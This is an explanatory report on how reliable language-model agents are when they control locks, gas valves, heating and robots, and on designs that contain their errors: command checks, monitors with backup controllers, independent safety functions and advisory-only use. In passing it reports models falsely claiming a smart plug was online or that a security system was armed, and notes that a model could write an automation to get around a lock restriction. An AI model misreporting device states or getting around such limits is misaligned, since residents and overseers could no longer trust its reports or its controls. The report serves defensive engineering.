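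Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is above 99.99% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check eight drafts and keep the best one. Pass^k suits a model that locks a front door every night, because a single failure leaves the house unlocked.

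If a model locks the door correctly on 99% of nights, the household should expect three or four failures a year. The chance of a year without a failure is 2.6%. For a 95% chance of a year without a failure, the model must fail on no more than about one night in 7,100.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A 90% average could instead come from a model that always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. This model has a 90% chance, rather than 43%, of succeeding every time if a randomly chosen request is repeated eight times. Repeating a failed request would not help with this model, although it can help when failures are random.

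Rabanser and colleagues have a measure of outcome consistency that distinguishes the two cases. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The overall consistency score is the average of the task scores. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. A task also scores 1 if all five runs fail, since a model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

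### Is reliability rising as fast as capability?

The Princeton study is the most direct attempt to answer this question. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the airline tasks, they used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

The researchers defined 12 measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs give similar results, and robustness covers how well a model handles rewording, changed data formats and faulty tools. Predictability covers whether a model's stated confidence matches its performance. Safety covers how often a model breaks rules and how serious the results are. They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

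Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models can solve a problem in more ways.

The models also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which would matter for a task such as closing a door and then bolting it.

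Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their average success rate, and they broke fewer rules on the airline tasks. However, on GAIA they were no better at telling their own correct answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. A hub that passed requests to a person whenever the model was unsure would need that ability.

The study covers only two benchmarks, neither with physical devices, and tests each with only one way of connecting the model to its tools. A language model judged whether the tested models broke rules, and the overall score depends on how the researchers chose to combine their measures. The study is good evidence that consistency has lagged behind accuracy, but it can't show how often a model would fail when controlling a lock or a valve.

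METR's measurements look more favourable at first. METR measures the length of a software task by how long human experts take to complete it. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026.

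| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

These values are rough. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time barely changed.

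METR reports very similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete at those success rates. On this measure, reliability is rising as fast as capability. In METR's current fit, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days. If the 80% horizon keeps pace, it will stay roughly 9 to 14 months behind, so a task that the best models complete half the time today should reach 80% success in about a year.

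This is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. An 80% success rate can also mean that a model always completes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. The Princeton researchers repeated tasks to test whether models succeeded consistently, and found little progress in consistency.

Safety functions also need success rates far above 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would distort the result more. It still expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

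Extending METR's curves to a 99% success rate gives horizons of about 20 seconds to three and a half minutes for the models in the table. These figures are extrapolations, and the curves may be wrong for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. Splitting a 30-minute job into 2-minute pieces may therefore do little to make a model more reliable on each piece.

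METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them in a November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

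Success rates in everyday work are lower than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which still leaves a failure rate of 54%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. These figures can't be applied to a home, because research is messier than locking a door, but they are a reason to distrust reliability claims based on tidy test tasks.

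A model can improve quickly and still be far from the failure rate that safety requires. In the best SimuHome result on explicit commands, the model left 12% of them undone, 60 times the 0.2% that the gas function allows. If, for illustration, that rate halved every year, it would take almost six years to reach 0.2%. Each halving would also double the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate the new rate.

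## Which system designs keep people safe when the model is wrong?

If nobody can test a language model well enough to trust it with a gas valve, the system around the model has to limit the harm its mistakes can cause. The table lists seven ways to do this, ordered from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Design | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Some errors, some of the time | Any error |
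| Output restricted to valid commands | Commands for missing devices or impossible settings | A valid command that nobody wanted |
| Command check with permissions and limits | Whatever its rules forbid | Whatever its rules allow |
| Confirmation by a person | Wrong commands that the person notices | Wrong commands that the person approves |
| Physical read-back | Jams and false reports of success | Wrong commands that the device carried out |
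| Monitor with a simple backup controller | Anything that pushes a measured quantity towards its limit | Dangers that the monitor does not measure |
| Separate safety function | One chosen hazard, whatever caused it | Its own failures, and other hazards |

The order is approximate, since a good command check protects a lock better than a monitor that reads the wrong sensor does. Most homes would need several of these designs.

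### Instructions and restricted output

Developers can instruct a model in its prompt never to unlock the door at night. This takes almost no effort, but the model can still produce the forbidden command.

*Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, tested whether better instructions reduce errors. Three language models each handled 390 commands in three simulated homes. A long prompt told them to check that every device existed and every setting was of the right type, and to start again if a check failed. Compared with a short prompt, it raised Qwen2.5 14B's share of correct commands by about two percentage points, to 89%. It made little difference to Gemma 3 12B and lowered Cogito 14B's share by about two points.

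Removing one instruction, which told the models to do nothing if no device was relevant, could matter far more. Without it, Gemma got 21% of commands right in the simplest home, compared with 87% under a step-by-step prompt that included it.

A stronger method stops the model from writing commands freely. In Masood and colleagues' system, Trail, the model only scores options that ordinary software takes from the home's list of devices. It first scores the rooms the request might refer to, then the devices in the chosen room, then the operations on the chosen device. With 10 rooms, 5 devices per room and 4 operations per device, the model compares 19 options in three steps instead of 200 complete commands.

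Each list also includes "none". Without that option, Trail would have to answer a request for a missing device by operating another one. Trail combines the model's probabilities for its three choices:

confidence = P(room) × P(device) × P(operation)

Trail multiplies the probabilities of the model's choices and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27. Three choices at 65% each give 0.65³, or about 0.27, so Trail can act on a command to which the model assigns a probability of just over one in four. Masood and colleagues used this threshold for all devices. It may be reasonable for a lamp, but a lock would need a higher one, which would also cause more refusals.

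In Trail, ordinary code does the arithmetic. If the room is at 21°C and someone asks for 2 degrees less, the code subtracts 2 from 21. Trail got 99.5% of requests right when the answer depended on a device's current setting, compared with 47% for the trained Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote its own commands. When the home's description hid or left out the ability the user wanted, Trail correctly refused 88.5% of requests, compared with 24.5% for the Qwen model.

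Across all the tests with changed homes and descriptions, Trail scored 85.3% and the trained model scored 69.8%. In familiar homes, Trail was slightly less accurate, at 86.2% against 89.7%. It was faster, with a median response time of about 0.17 seconds.

A valid command can still be wrong. Trail set the thermostat to 26°C when asked to make a 21°C room "a bit warmer". It also got only 68.5% of requests right in homes with unfamiliar rooms and device types. Needless refusals and wrong actions count as the same kind of error, so the scores don't measure how often Trail would do something dangerous. Masood and colleagues list a garage door among the device types, but no lock or gas valve.

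### A command check with permissions and limits

A command check is ordinary software between the model and the devices. It can apply to any model, including one that writes commands freely, and it can enforce rules about who may do what and when.

Hewitt built a simple design called a gatekeeper, which blocks any part of a command that does not match a file listing each device, its settings and their allowed values. In the test, a laptop played 390 recorded commands to a microphone 40 centimetres away. Speech software transcribed them, and Qwen2.5 14B turned the text into commands for simulated devices.

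The gatekeeper blocked 35 commands (a summary table in the thesis implies 36). Sixteen gave a setting a value it did not support, 12 named a feature the device lacked, five were out of range, and two named a device that did not exist. One would have set the air conditioning to 95 degrees. Another would have recorded a bedroom window as locked, although the window could only open and close. The long prompt had already instructed the model to make these checks, so the gatekeeper's software rules caught errors that the prompt had failed to prevent.

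The home ended up in the right state after 320 of the 390 commands, or 82%. Even if the 70 failures include every command the gatekeeper blocked, about 35 commands went wrong without being blocked. The system probably misheard some of these, and the model may have failed to act on others.

Hewitt describes the gatekeeper as a guarantee against unsafe commands if its rules are accurate. But the gatekeeper can block only what its rules define as unsafe. The thesis's example rule for a front-door lock allows both "locked" and "unlocked", so a mistaken command to unlock the door would pass.

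An earlier, text-only test in the thesis shows how this could happen. In one response, Qwen2.5 turned on the security camera, locked the front door and listed the garage door as "unlocked", with the explanation "Enabled security measures to guard the home". The garage entry may only have repeated the door's existing state, but the resident would still have gone to bed with the garage unlocked. When another user asked it to enable "arming", the model switched on an alarm clock and wrongly reported that it had armed the security system. Both commands used real devices and plausible values.

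Stricter rules can depend on circumstances. For example, a check could block the bolt from extending unless a sensor shows that the door is closed, or block the gas valve from opening while the detector reports gas. Hewitt proposed similar rules, such as never disabling the security system at night, and limits on what each person may do, but did not test them. Trail already checks the user's permissions.

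These rules need sensor readings that the model cannot alter. In the power-cut study, GPT-5-mini published a false message that a smart plug was online. A command check that trusted the same channel could approve a dangerous command based on a reading the model had written.

The check adds very little delay. Hewitt's complete system took 2.7 seconds on average, including a one-second pause to make sure the speaker had finished. Maintenance is a greater burden, because someone has to describe every device correctly and update the file whenever the home changes. The check blocks harmless commands when an entry is missing and lets dangerous ones through when an entry is careless.

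Hewitt suggests that the gatekeeper could correct commands that are almost valid, for example by moving an out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one. People would then have to repeat some requests less often, but the air conditioner's permitted range was 14 to 35 degrees, so a request for 95 would have set it to 35. Rejecting the command and asking what the person meant is safer.

### Confirmation and read-back

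A person asked to confirm a command can catch a valid one that nobody wanted, provided the question describes the command accurately. In Hewitt's text-only test, 12 of 390 explanations did not match the model's commands. A model might ask "Shall I secure the house?" while preparing to unlock the garage. Fixed software should write the question from the command, such as "Unlock the garage door?"

The hub also needs to verify who is confirming a command. Someone who can shout a command through the letterbox can also shout "yes", so the hub could require a tap on a resident's phone before unlocking the door. Hewitt suggests using a smartwatch to authorise safety-critical actions, but the thesis doesn't test that idea either.

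The system should ask for confirmation only before the more dangerous of two opposite actions. It should ask before opening a gas valve, but it should close the valve during a leak without waiting for an answer. Similarly, it should ask a resident to confirm a request to unlock the door but not a request to lock it.

In physical read-back, a sensor measures what the device did after a command, and the hub compares the measurement with the command. For the front door, this requires a sensor on the bolt and another on the door. Read-back catches a jammed bolt, as well as a "locked" message that the model output without sending a command. It usually adds a few seconds and requires an extra sensor.

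If the model wrongly unlocks the door, the sensor reading will match the command, so comparing the two will not reveal the mistake. It is better to compare the reading with what the household wants at that hour. At one minute past eleven, for example, a fixed rule could check that the front door is closed and locked, and sound the bedroom speaker if it is not. This would catch the problem whether the cause was a wrong command, a missing command or a jam.

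The position of a gas valve's handle or motor is weaker evidence that the danger is passing than a falling gas reading, because a fully closed valve can still leak past a worn seal. The hub should therefore keep sounding the alarm until the reading falls, even if the valve registers as closed.

### What these layers do for the front door

Suppose the model in the illustrative home sends the front-door lock ten commands a day and 1% of them are wrong, or about 36 a year. If 60% of the wrong commands are invalid, a command check rejects about 22 a year, and about 15 reach the next stage. If a resident has to confirm each command and catches 90% of the remaining errors, between one and two a year reach the lock.

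Each of these steps adds work. About 22 times a year, someone has to repeat a request that the check rejected. The resident also has to answer about 3,630 confirmation questions a year to catch 13 errors, which takes ten hours at ten seconds each. Only about one question in 250 concerns a wrong command, so the resident may soon start approving commands out of habit.

Assuming that the resident catches 90% of wrong commands is generous. That rate matches HSE's typical figure for a human operator, but a tired resident may do worse. The errors that pass a command check are also the plausible ones, which people may find harder to notice. If the resident catches only half of them, about seven wrong commands a year reach the lock.

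Removing the model's permission to unlock the door is simpler and more effective. The model then cannot wrongly unlock it, however many unlock commands it sends and however tired the resident is. The model can still fail to lock the door, but the eleven o'clock check would catch that.

A restriction on what the model can do to a device has to cover every way the model can control that device. In Home Assistant, exposing a lock to the assistant lets the model lock and unlock it. The household could instead expose a script that only locks the door, with a read-only copy of the lock's state. If the model can also write and activate automations, it could create one that unlocks the door at midnight, so the same limit has to apply to any automation it writes.

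### Handing over to a simpler controller

Permissions work well for a lock, which has only a few commands. They are less useful when a model continuously adjusts a heater or steers a robot, because a series of small adjustments can be dangerous even if each one is harmless. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, in which a monitor takes control from the model before the equipment reaches a dangerous condition.

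In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the equipment in normal conditions, a simple controller that engineers can verify serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. The complex controller does not have to be reliable, so in principle it could be a language model.

The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to recover. Suppose that a language model manages the heating in the illustrative home and that the pipes are at risk when the indoor temperature falls below 5°C. In a hard frost the house cools by up to 2 degrees an hour, and an ordinary thermostat needs an hour to stop the fall. The thermometer may be wrong by half a degree. The monitor must hand over at:

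5 + (2 × 1) + 0.5 = 7.5°C

If the monitor checks the temperature only every half hour, it needs another degree of margin, which raises the handover point to 8.5°C. The monitor can also hand over control if the model stops responding, so losing the internet connection would not let the pipes freeze. But it cannot help if the boiler is broken, because both controllers use the same boiler. It also needs a fixed safe state, so it would not suit a front door, whose safe state depends on the hazard.

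Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied a related method to robots steered by GPT-4o. Before a robot moves, their software works out where each plan could take it.

The researchers first recorded 600 steps of the robot's movement in an empty space. During a run, GPT-4o received the robot's position, its distance readings and its goal, and returned a plan made up of a short series of speeds and turns. For each step, the software used the recorded data to calculate a region containing every position the robot could reach, allowing for errors in its movement. If none of these regions touched an obstacle, the robot could begin the plan. Otherwise, the software tried to adjust the speeds and turns. If it could not find a safe adjustment in time, the robot went back to its previous safe plan, which ended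 in a stop.

This design allows a mathematical proof of safety. At the start, the robot can avoid a collision by standing still. At every later step, either the new plan is safe or the previous safe plan is still available. The robot therefore always has a safe option, whatever GPT-4o produces.

The check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten steps. GPT-4o could supply at most about 1.5 plans a second, so the robot spent longer waiting for the model than for the check. Hafez and colleagues report that a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had no collisions. They also steered a physical model car around obstacles. They do not report the number of runs, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof.

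The proof assumes that obstacles do not move and that the robot detects all of them instantly. A toddler who walks into the room breaks the first assumption, and a glass door that the laser sensor misses breaks the second. The researchers point to methods for handling obstacles that move, which could extend their work, but they did not test these methods.

### A safety function the model cannot touch

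Unlike a monitor, which still shares equipment with the model, a separate safety function has its own sensor and its own way to act, so it can work even when the model, the hub and the internet connection have all failed. Engineers call such an independent safeguard a protection layer.

In the example home, the gas detector could have a switch on the wire that powers the spring-closed valve. If the hub's switch is on the same wire, either device can close the valve, and neither can keep it open when the other cuts the power. After any closure, the valve stays shut until someone checks the burners and presses a button on the valve.

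With this arrangement, the safety calculation no longer includes the hub. If the valve is tested every six months, the detector's PFD of 0.0008 and the valve's 0.00075 add up to 0.00155. This meets the home's target of 0.002 whatever the model does, as long as the model can't silence the detector or cause more leaks. The table shows what happens if it can, using the same illustrative home and a tolerable rate of one accident in 10,000 years.

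| What the model can do | Leaks a year | Chance that a leak goes unanswered | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the detector and close the valve | 0.05 | 0.00155 | 12,900 years |
| Also silence the detector, for 20 hours a year | 0.05 | 0.0038 | 5,200 years |
| Also open the valve, which raises leaks tenfold | 0.5 | 0.00155 | 1,290 years |

Letting the model silence the detector could produce the result in the second row. Suppose a cleaning spray sets off the detector 20 times a year, and each time the resident asks the model to silence it for an hour. If silencing also disables the switch, the switch is disabled for 20 hours, or 0.23% of the year, which exceeds the allowance of 0.2%. The detector should therefore have a button that mutes only the sound, and no command from the hub should disable the switch.

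In the third row, the model's own errors, such as restoring gas to an unlit burner, raise the number of dangerous leaks from 0.05 to 0.5 a year. The detector and valve are as reliable as before but have to act ten times as often. The required PFD falls from 0.002 to 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, which is in SIL 3. The household would need equipment almost eight times as reliable, or it could keep the button on the valve and never let the model open the valve.

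Even an independent safety function can fail or close the valve needlessly. It covers only the hazard it measures, so a detector for cooking gas may not respond to carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. But it does not have to interpret what a resident meant, so engineers can specify and test it in the usual way.

### Letting the model draft a rule for other software to run

A model can also be useful without taking part in control. It can turn a household's request into a written rule, which software or a person checks once. Ordinary software then runs the rule, so no model is needed when it takes effect.

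Software can check automation rules more thoroughly than it can check a model. Suppose a household wants to be sure that no automation unlocks the front door unless the smoke alarm is sounding. If the rules depend on four true-or-false conditions, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations, and a program can try them all. With 20 conditions there are about a million, which is still easy for a computer. Rules that depend on timing or the order of events need more elaborate methods.

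The check covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. In one of Hewitt's demonstrations, a user asked the assistant to turn the heating off when it was hot inside. Qwen2.5 drafted a rule that turned the heating off above 25 degrees. The rule followed the request but had no instruction to turn the heating on again. A checker that looked only for valid devices and values would have accepted the rule. It would have found the gap if it had also been given the requirement "the heating must come on below 8 degrees".

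*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) tested this division of labour on a harder problem: steering a simulated vehicle to a target without hitting obstacles. GPT-4o translated an ordinary-language description of the obstacles and target into a formal specification. A program called Dionysos then built the controller.

Dionysos divides the map into small cells. For each cell and each possible steering command, it works out every cell the vehicle might enter next. It then searches for a set of commands that always brings the vehicle to the target and never takes it into a cell with an obstacle. The resulting controller is correct if the specification and the description of the vehicle are correct.

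The researchers wrote 20 problems, each in three wordings. GPT-4o got 7 of the 60 versions right when it tried to solve them directly, and 34 when it wrote only the specification. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared each specification with the original description and asked for corrections, which raised the number of correct versions to 39 and blocked most of the remaining errors.

Bayat and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 20% to 80%, but they count a problem as solved if any one of its three wordings worked. With both copies of GPT-4o, only 10 of the 20 problems worked in all three wordings. A person normally gives an instruction once, so the success rate across all 60 wordings, 65% (39 of 60), is a better guide to what a user would experience.

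GPT-4o never wrote an invalid specification. All its errors were in meaning, such as putting an obstacle in the wrong place. Dionysos would then produce a controller that provably avoided the wrong area and might drive into the real obstacle. Bell's warning that most mistakes are in the specification applies here too, because the mathematical guarantee covers only the steps after the model writes the specification.

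The second copy of GPT-4o is also a weak safeguard because it has the same training as the first. When the two exchanged corrections for several rounds, the first sometimes produced wrong specifications that the second accepted. So the researchers allowed only two rounds, and they acknowledge that the method lacks formal guarantees. An engineer could check the specification for a fixed site, such as a warehouse, against a floor plan before any vehicle moves, because a misplaced shelf is much easier to see on a map than in a stream of steering commands.

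### Do the limits make the model useless?

One objection is that each of these designs takes away some of the flexibility that makes people want a language model. If the model can't unlock the door, open the valve or act without permission, a household has little reason to replace its old switches.

The tests give little support to this objection as it applies to command checks. Most of the commands that Hewitt's gatekeeper blocked could not have worked anyway, because the device or setting did not exist. Trail lost 3.5 percentage points in familiar homes but gained 15.5 in changed ones, and it responded faster than the model that wrote its own commands. It could learn nicknames and preferences, such as which lamp a resident calls "the front light". This memory raised its accuracy from 27.7% to 75.6% on requests that depended on earlier conversation, so a system can restrict a model's output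 and still let people speak naturally.

A better check can also make a system more useful. The filter that Hafez and colleagues built looked several steps ahead and let the robot pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle. A simpler filter, which looked only one step ahead, had to keep the robot 0.5 metres away and still allowed some collisions. With that much clearance on each side, the robot could not get through an 80-centimetre doorway.

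Removing permissions has a more noticeable drawback. Someone who uses a wheelchair may rely on a spoken command to open the front door, and a resident may want to let in a neighbour while at work. Neither of them needs a language model for this. The hub can recognise a fixed phrase before the request reaches the model, ask for a code, and unlock the door by an ordinary rule. Having to remember the phrase is less convenient, but only slightly if the resident can still use any wording for the other 50 requests of the day.

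The objection is strongest when useful settings lie close to dangerous ones. Households don't want a living room at 8°C, so a monitor that takes over at that temperature doesn't block any setting they would use. But a chemical plant may run most efficiently just below its pressure limit, so a monitor with a wide safety margin would rule out the settings that made the model worth installing. The operator could narrow the margin with faster sensors and a quicker backup controller. If that costs more than the model saves, an ordinary controller is the better choice.

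## Does limiting the model to advice remove the risk?

The chemical plant's operator could also keep the model but let it only give advice. The model could report that the pressure is rising, and a person would decide whether to move the valve. The model then can't move the valve by mistake, but its advice can still lead the person to move it wrongly or fail to move it when they should.

### What makes a design advisory-only

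A design is advisory-only if the model receives readings but has no path for sending commands back, and a person with other instruments decides what to do. Instructing the model only to give advice is not enough. CISA prefers designs that push data out of a plant's network, so that the AI system has no standing connection into it.

In the illustrative home, the hub could send a copy of its readings to a tablet every minute, and a model on the tablet could answer questions about them. The model would have no tools to operate devices, write automations or change the hub's records, so it could not make a failed device appear to be working, as GPT-5-mini did with the smart plug.

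Several language models that advise industrial operators exist or are in development. *eGridGPT*, from the US energy laboratory NLR, describes a language model that suggests actions to power-grid operators and simulates their effects. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes GPT-4o guiding the operators of a test rig. The model recommended raising a control setting in steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, and it flagged impossible readings such as negative flow rates. The test covered only one procedure, starting the rig from idle, so it provides little evidence of how often such advice would be wrong.

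Two similar arrangements give the model more authority.

| Arrangement | What the model can do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | Recommend closing a valve | The valve stays open |
| Action after approval | Prepare the command, which goes out when someone approves it | The valve stays open |
| Action unless someone objects | Send the command after a countdown | The valve closes |

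People can come to approve a model's advice out of habit, as with the confirmation questions about the front door. They still have formal authority, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that automated advice can weaken the judgement they use to exercise it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how operators of US Patriot missiles fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the classification and to training that had not stressed checking it.

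If the model can only give advice, an operator has to walk to the valve or enter the command, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake, but they may still act without looking at the gauge.

### Why advice is easier to defend

A person can reject a wrong recommendation before it does harm. They may have information that was missing from the model's input, for example that an electrician disconnected a sensor that morning.

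The designer also has much less to prove. An engineer can show that the model can't open the gas valve by inspecting the connections and permissions instead of testing the model on thousands of leaks. The separate detector and valve keep their combined PFD of 0.00155 whatever the model's error rate is.

That figure assumes that the advice doesn't change how residents treat the equipment. Suppose the detector closes the valve and a resident asks whether it is safe to press the reset button. If the model wrongly answers that all the burners are off, the resident may restore the gas to an open burner, with the same result as if the model had opened the valve itself. A resident might also unplug the detector because the model dismissed the last three alarms as cooking fumes. Any argument that an advisory model is safe therefore has to cover how people respond to it, which is harder to check than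 wiring.

### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system did not flag.

Aviation researchers were the first to study this systematically. In the simulator experiments that Stein reviews, pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations even when other evidence contradicted them. Some shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. Operators' predictions about their own behavior are therefore poor evidence that they will catch a model's errors.

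Most experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

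The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

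A larger study in Stein's review did measure clinicians' accuracy without advice. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. At those rates, accurate advice would have to be roughly two and a half to four times as common as biased advice before the tool improved accuracy overall.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

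Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement 38 times (7%) and corrected a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

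*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used specialists on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong advice on easy identification tasks were about 60% lower for participants from the US military academy at West Point than for the general public. A plant operator who is affected by the result may well check more carefully than an online worker. The mammography results are a reason not to count on this, since those radiologists were also specialists doing familiar work.

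There is less evidence from control rooms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI adviser that was not a language model. The adviser improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warned that it could also make operators rely on it too much and be less aware of the plant's condition.

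### When the adviser waits for a question

Advice can also fail because nobody asks for it. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) recreated mountain take-off accidents in a flight simulator with 23 pilots. One group could consult a chatbot built on Claude 3 Opus that had access to aircraft manuals. The other group had LISA, a program that read the same flight data as the pilot and gave short warnings without being asked. Both systems only gave advice, and the pilots flew the aircraft by hand.

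In the first scenario, the engine was losing power, and the pilot's only sign of this was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of about 2,700. The correct response was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

In the second scenario, only two of the 11 consulted the chatbot again. It gave both of them a wrong flap setting, which contributed to their crashes. Seven of the 11 failed this scenario, while everyone with LISA succeeded. At least five of the seven had not consulted the chatbot, so its bad advice explains at most two of the failures.

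Arnold and colleagues did not test a group without an assistant, and the model they used, Claude 3 Opus, is now old. A newer model might give the correct flap setting. But even a perfect chatbot would not have mentioned the engine if it only answered questions, because the pilots did not know there was anything to ask.

### False alarms and lost skills

A language model that gives unprompted advice can give it too often. People who receive repeated alerts about harmless events learn to ignore later ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear plant operators, links frequent false alarms to overlooked critical alarms, because operators must spend effort working out which ones are real. A language model that flags many normal situations could therefore make a working alarm less effective.

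Long periods of success carry a different risk, because the operator may stop checking the model's advice. A model that misses 5% of hazards still has about an even chance of catching the first 13. In the illustrative home, with one gas leak in 20 years, the residents would never see enough leaks to learn how reliable the model is.

CISA warns that operators could also lose the manual skills they need when an AI system fails, but offers no measurements. Stein mentions Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The crew did not carry out the manual recovery that the situation required. Stein cautions against blaming automation bias alone, but the accident shows how hard it can be to take over when automation fails.

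### How much does a second watcher add?

Suppose that a model and an operator both watch a plant for hazards and that each misses 5% of them. If they miss hazards independently, and the operator acts on every correct alert, the share that both miss is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that the operator takes the model's silence as a sign that all is well, and so misses half of the hazards that the model misses. The share that both miss is then:

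0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

This is ten times as many, although the model is exactly as accurate as before. The table adds two other cases, also illustrative.

| What the operator does | Hazards that nobody acts on |
|---|---|
| Watches as carefully as without the model | 0.25% |
| Misses half of the hazards on which the model is silent | 2.5% |
| Looks only when the model raises an alert | 5% |
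| Misses half of the hazards on which the model is silent, and dismisses one correct alert in ten | 12% |

An operator working alone would have missed 5%. An operator who looks only when alerted gains nothing from the model, and one who also dismisses some correct alerts does worse than with no model. In that last case, 9.5 of the 12 percentage points come from the correct alerts that the operator dismissed.

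A less accurate model can do harm even if the operator acts on every alert. If the operator misses 5% of hazards when working alone and would miss half of those the model misses, the model has to miss fewer than 10% to be an improvement. On SmartBench's snapshots of homes, the lowest miss rate for any model was 14.4%, so the operator and model together would miss 7.2%. The same model missed only 9% of the abnormal event logs, but it also flagged 78.2% of the normal ones, so few operators would keep acting on its alerts.

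Shared sensors, like bias, can cause the operator to miss the same hazards as the model. If 1% of hazards involve a broken sensor that both rely on, both will miss at least 1% of hazards, however carefully the operator watches. Adding a second operator may not solve the problem. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

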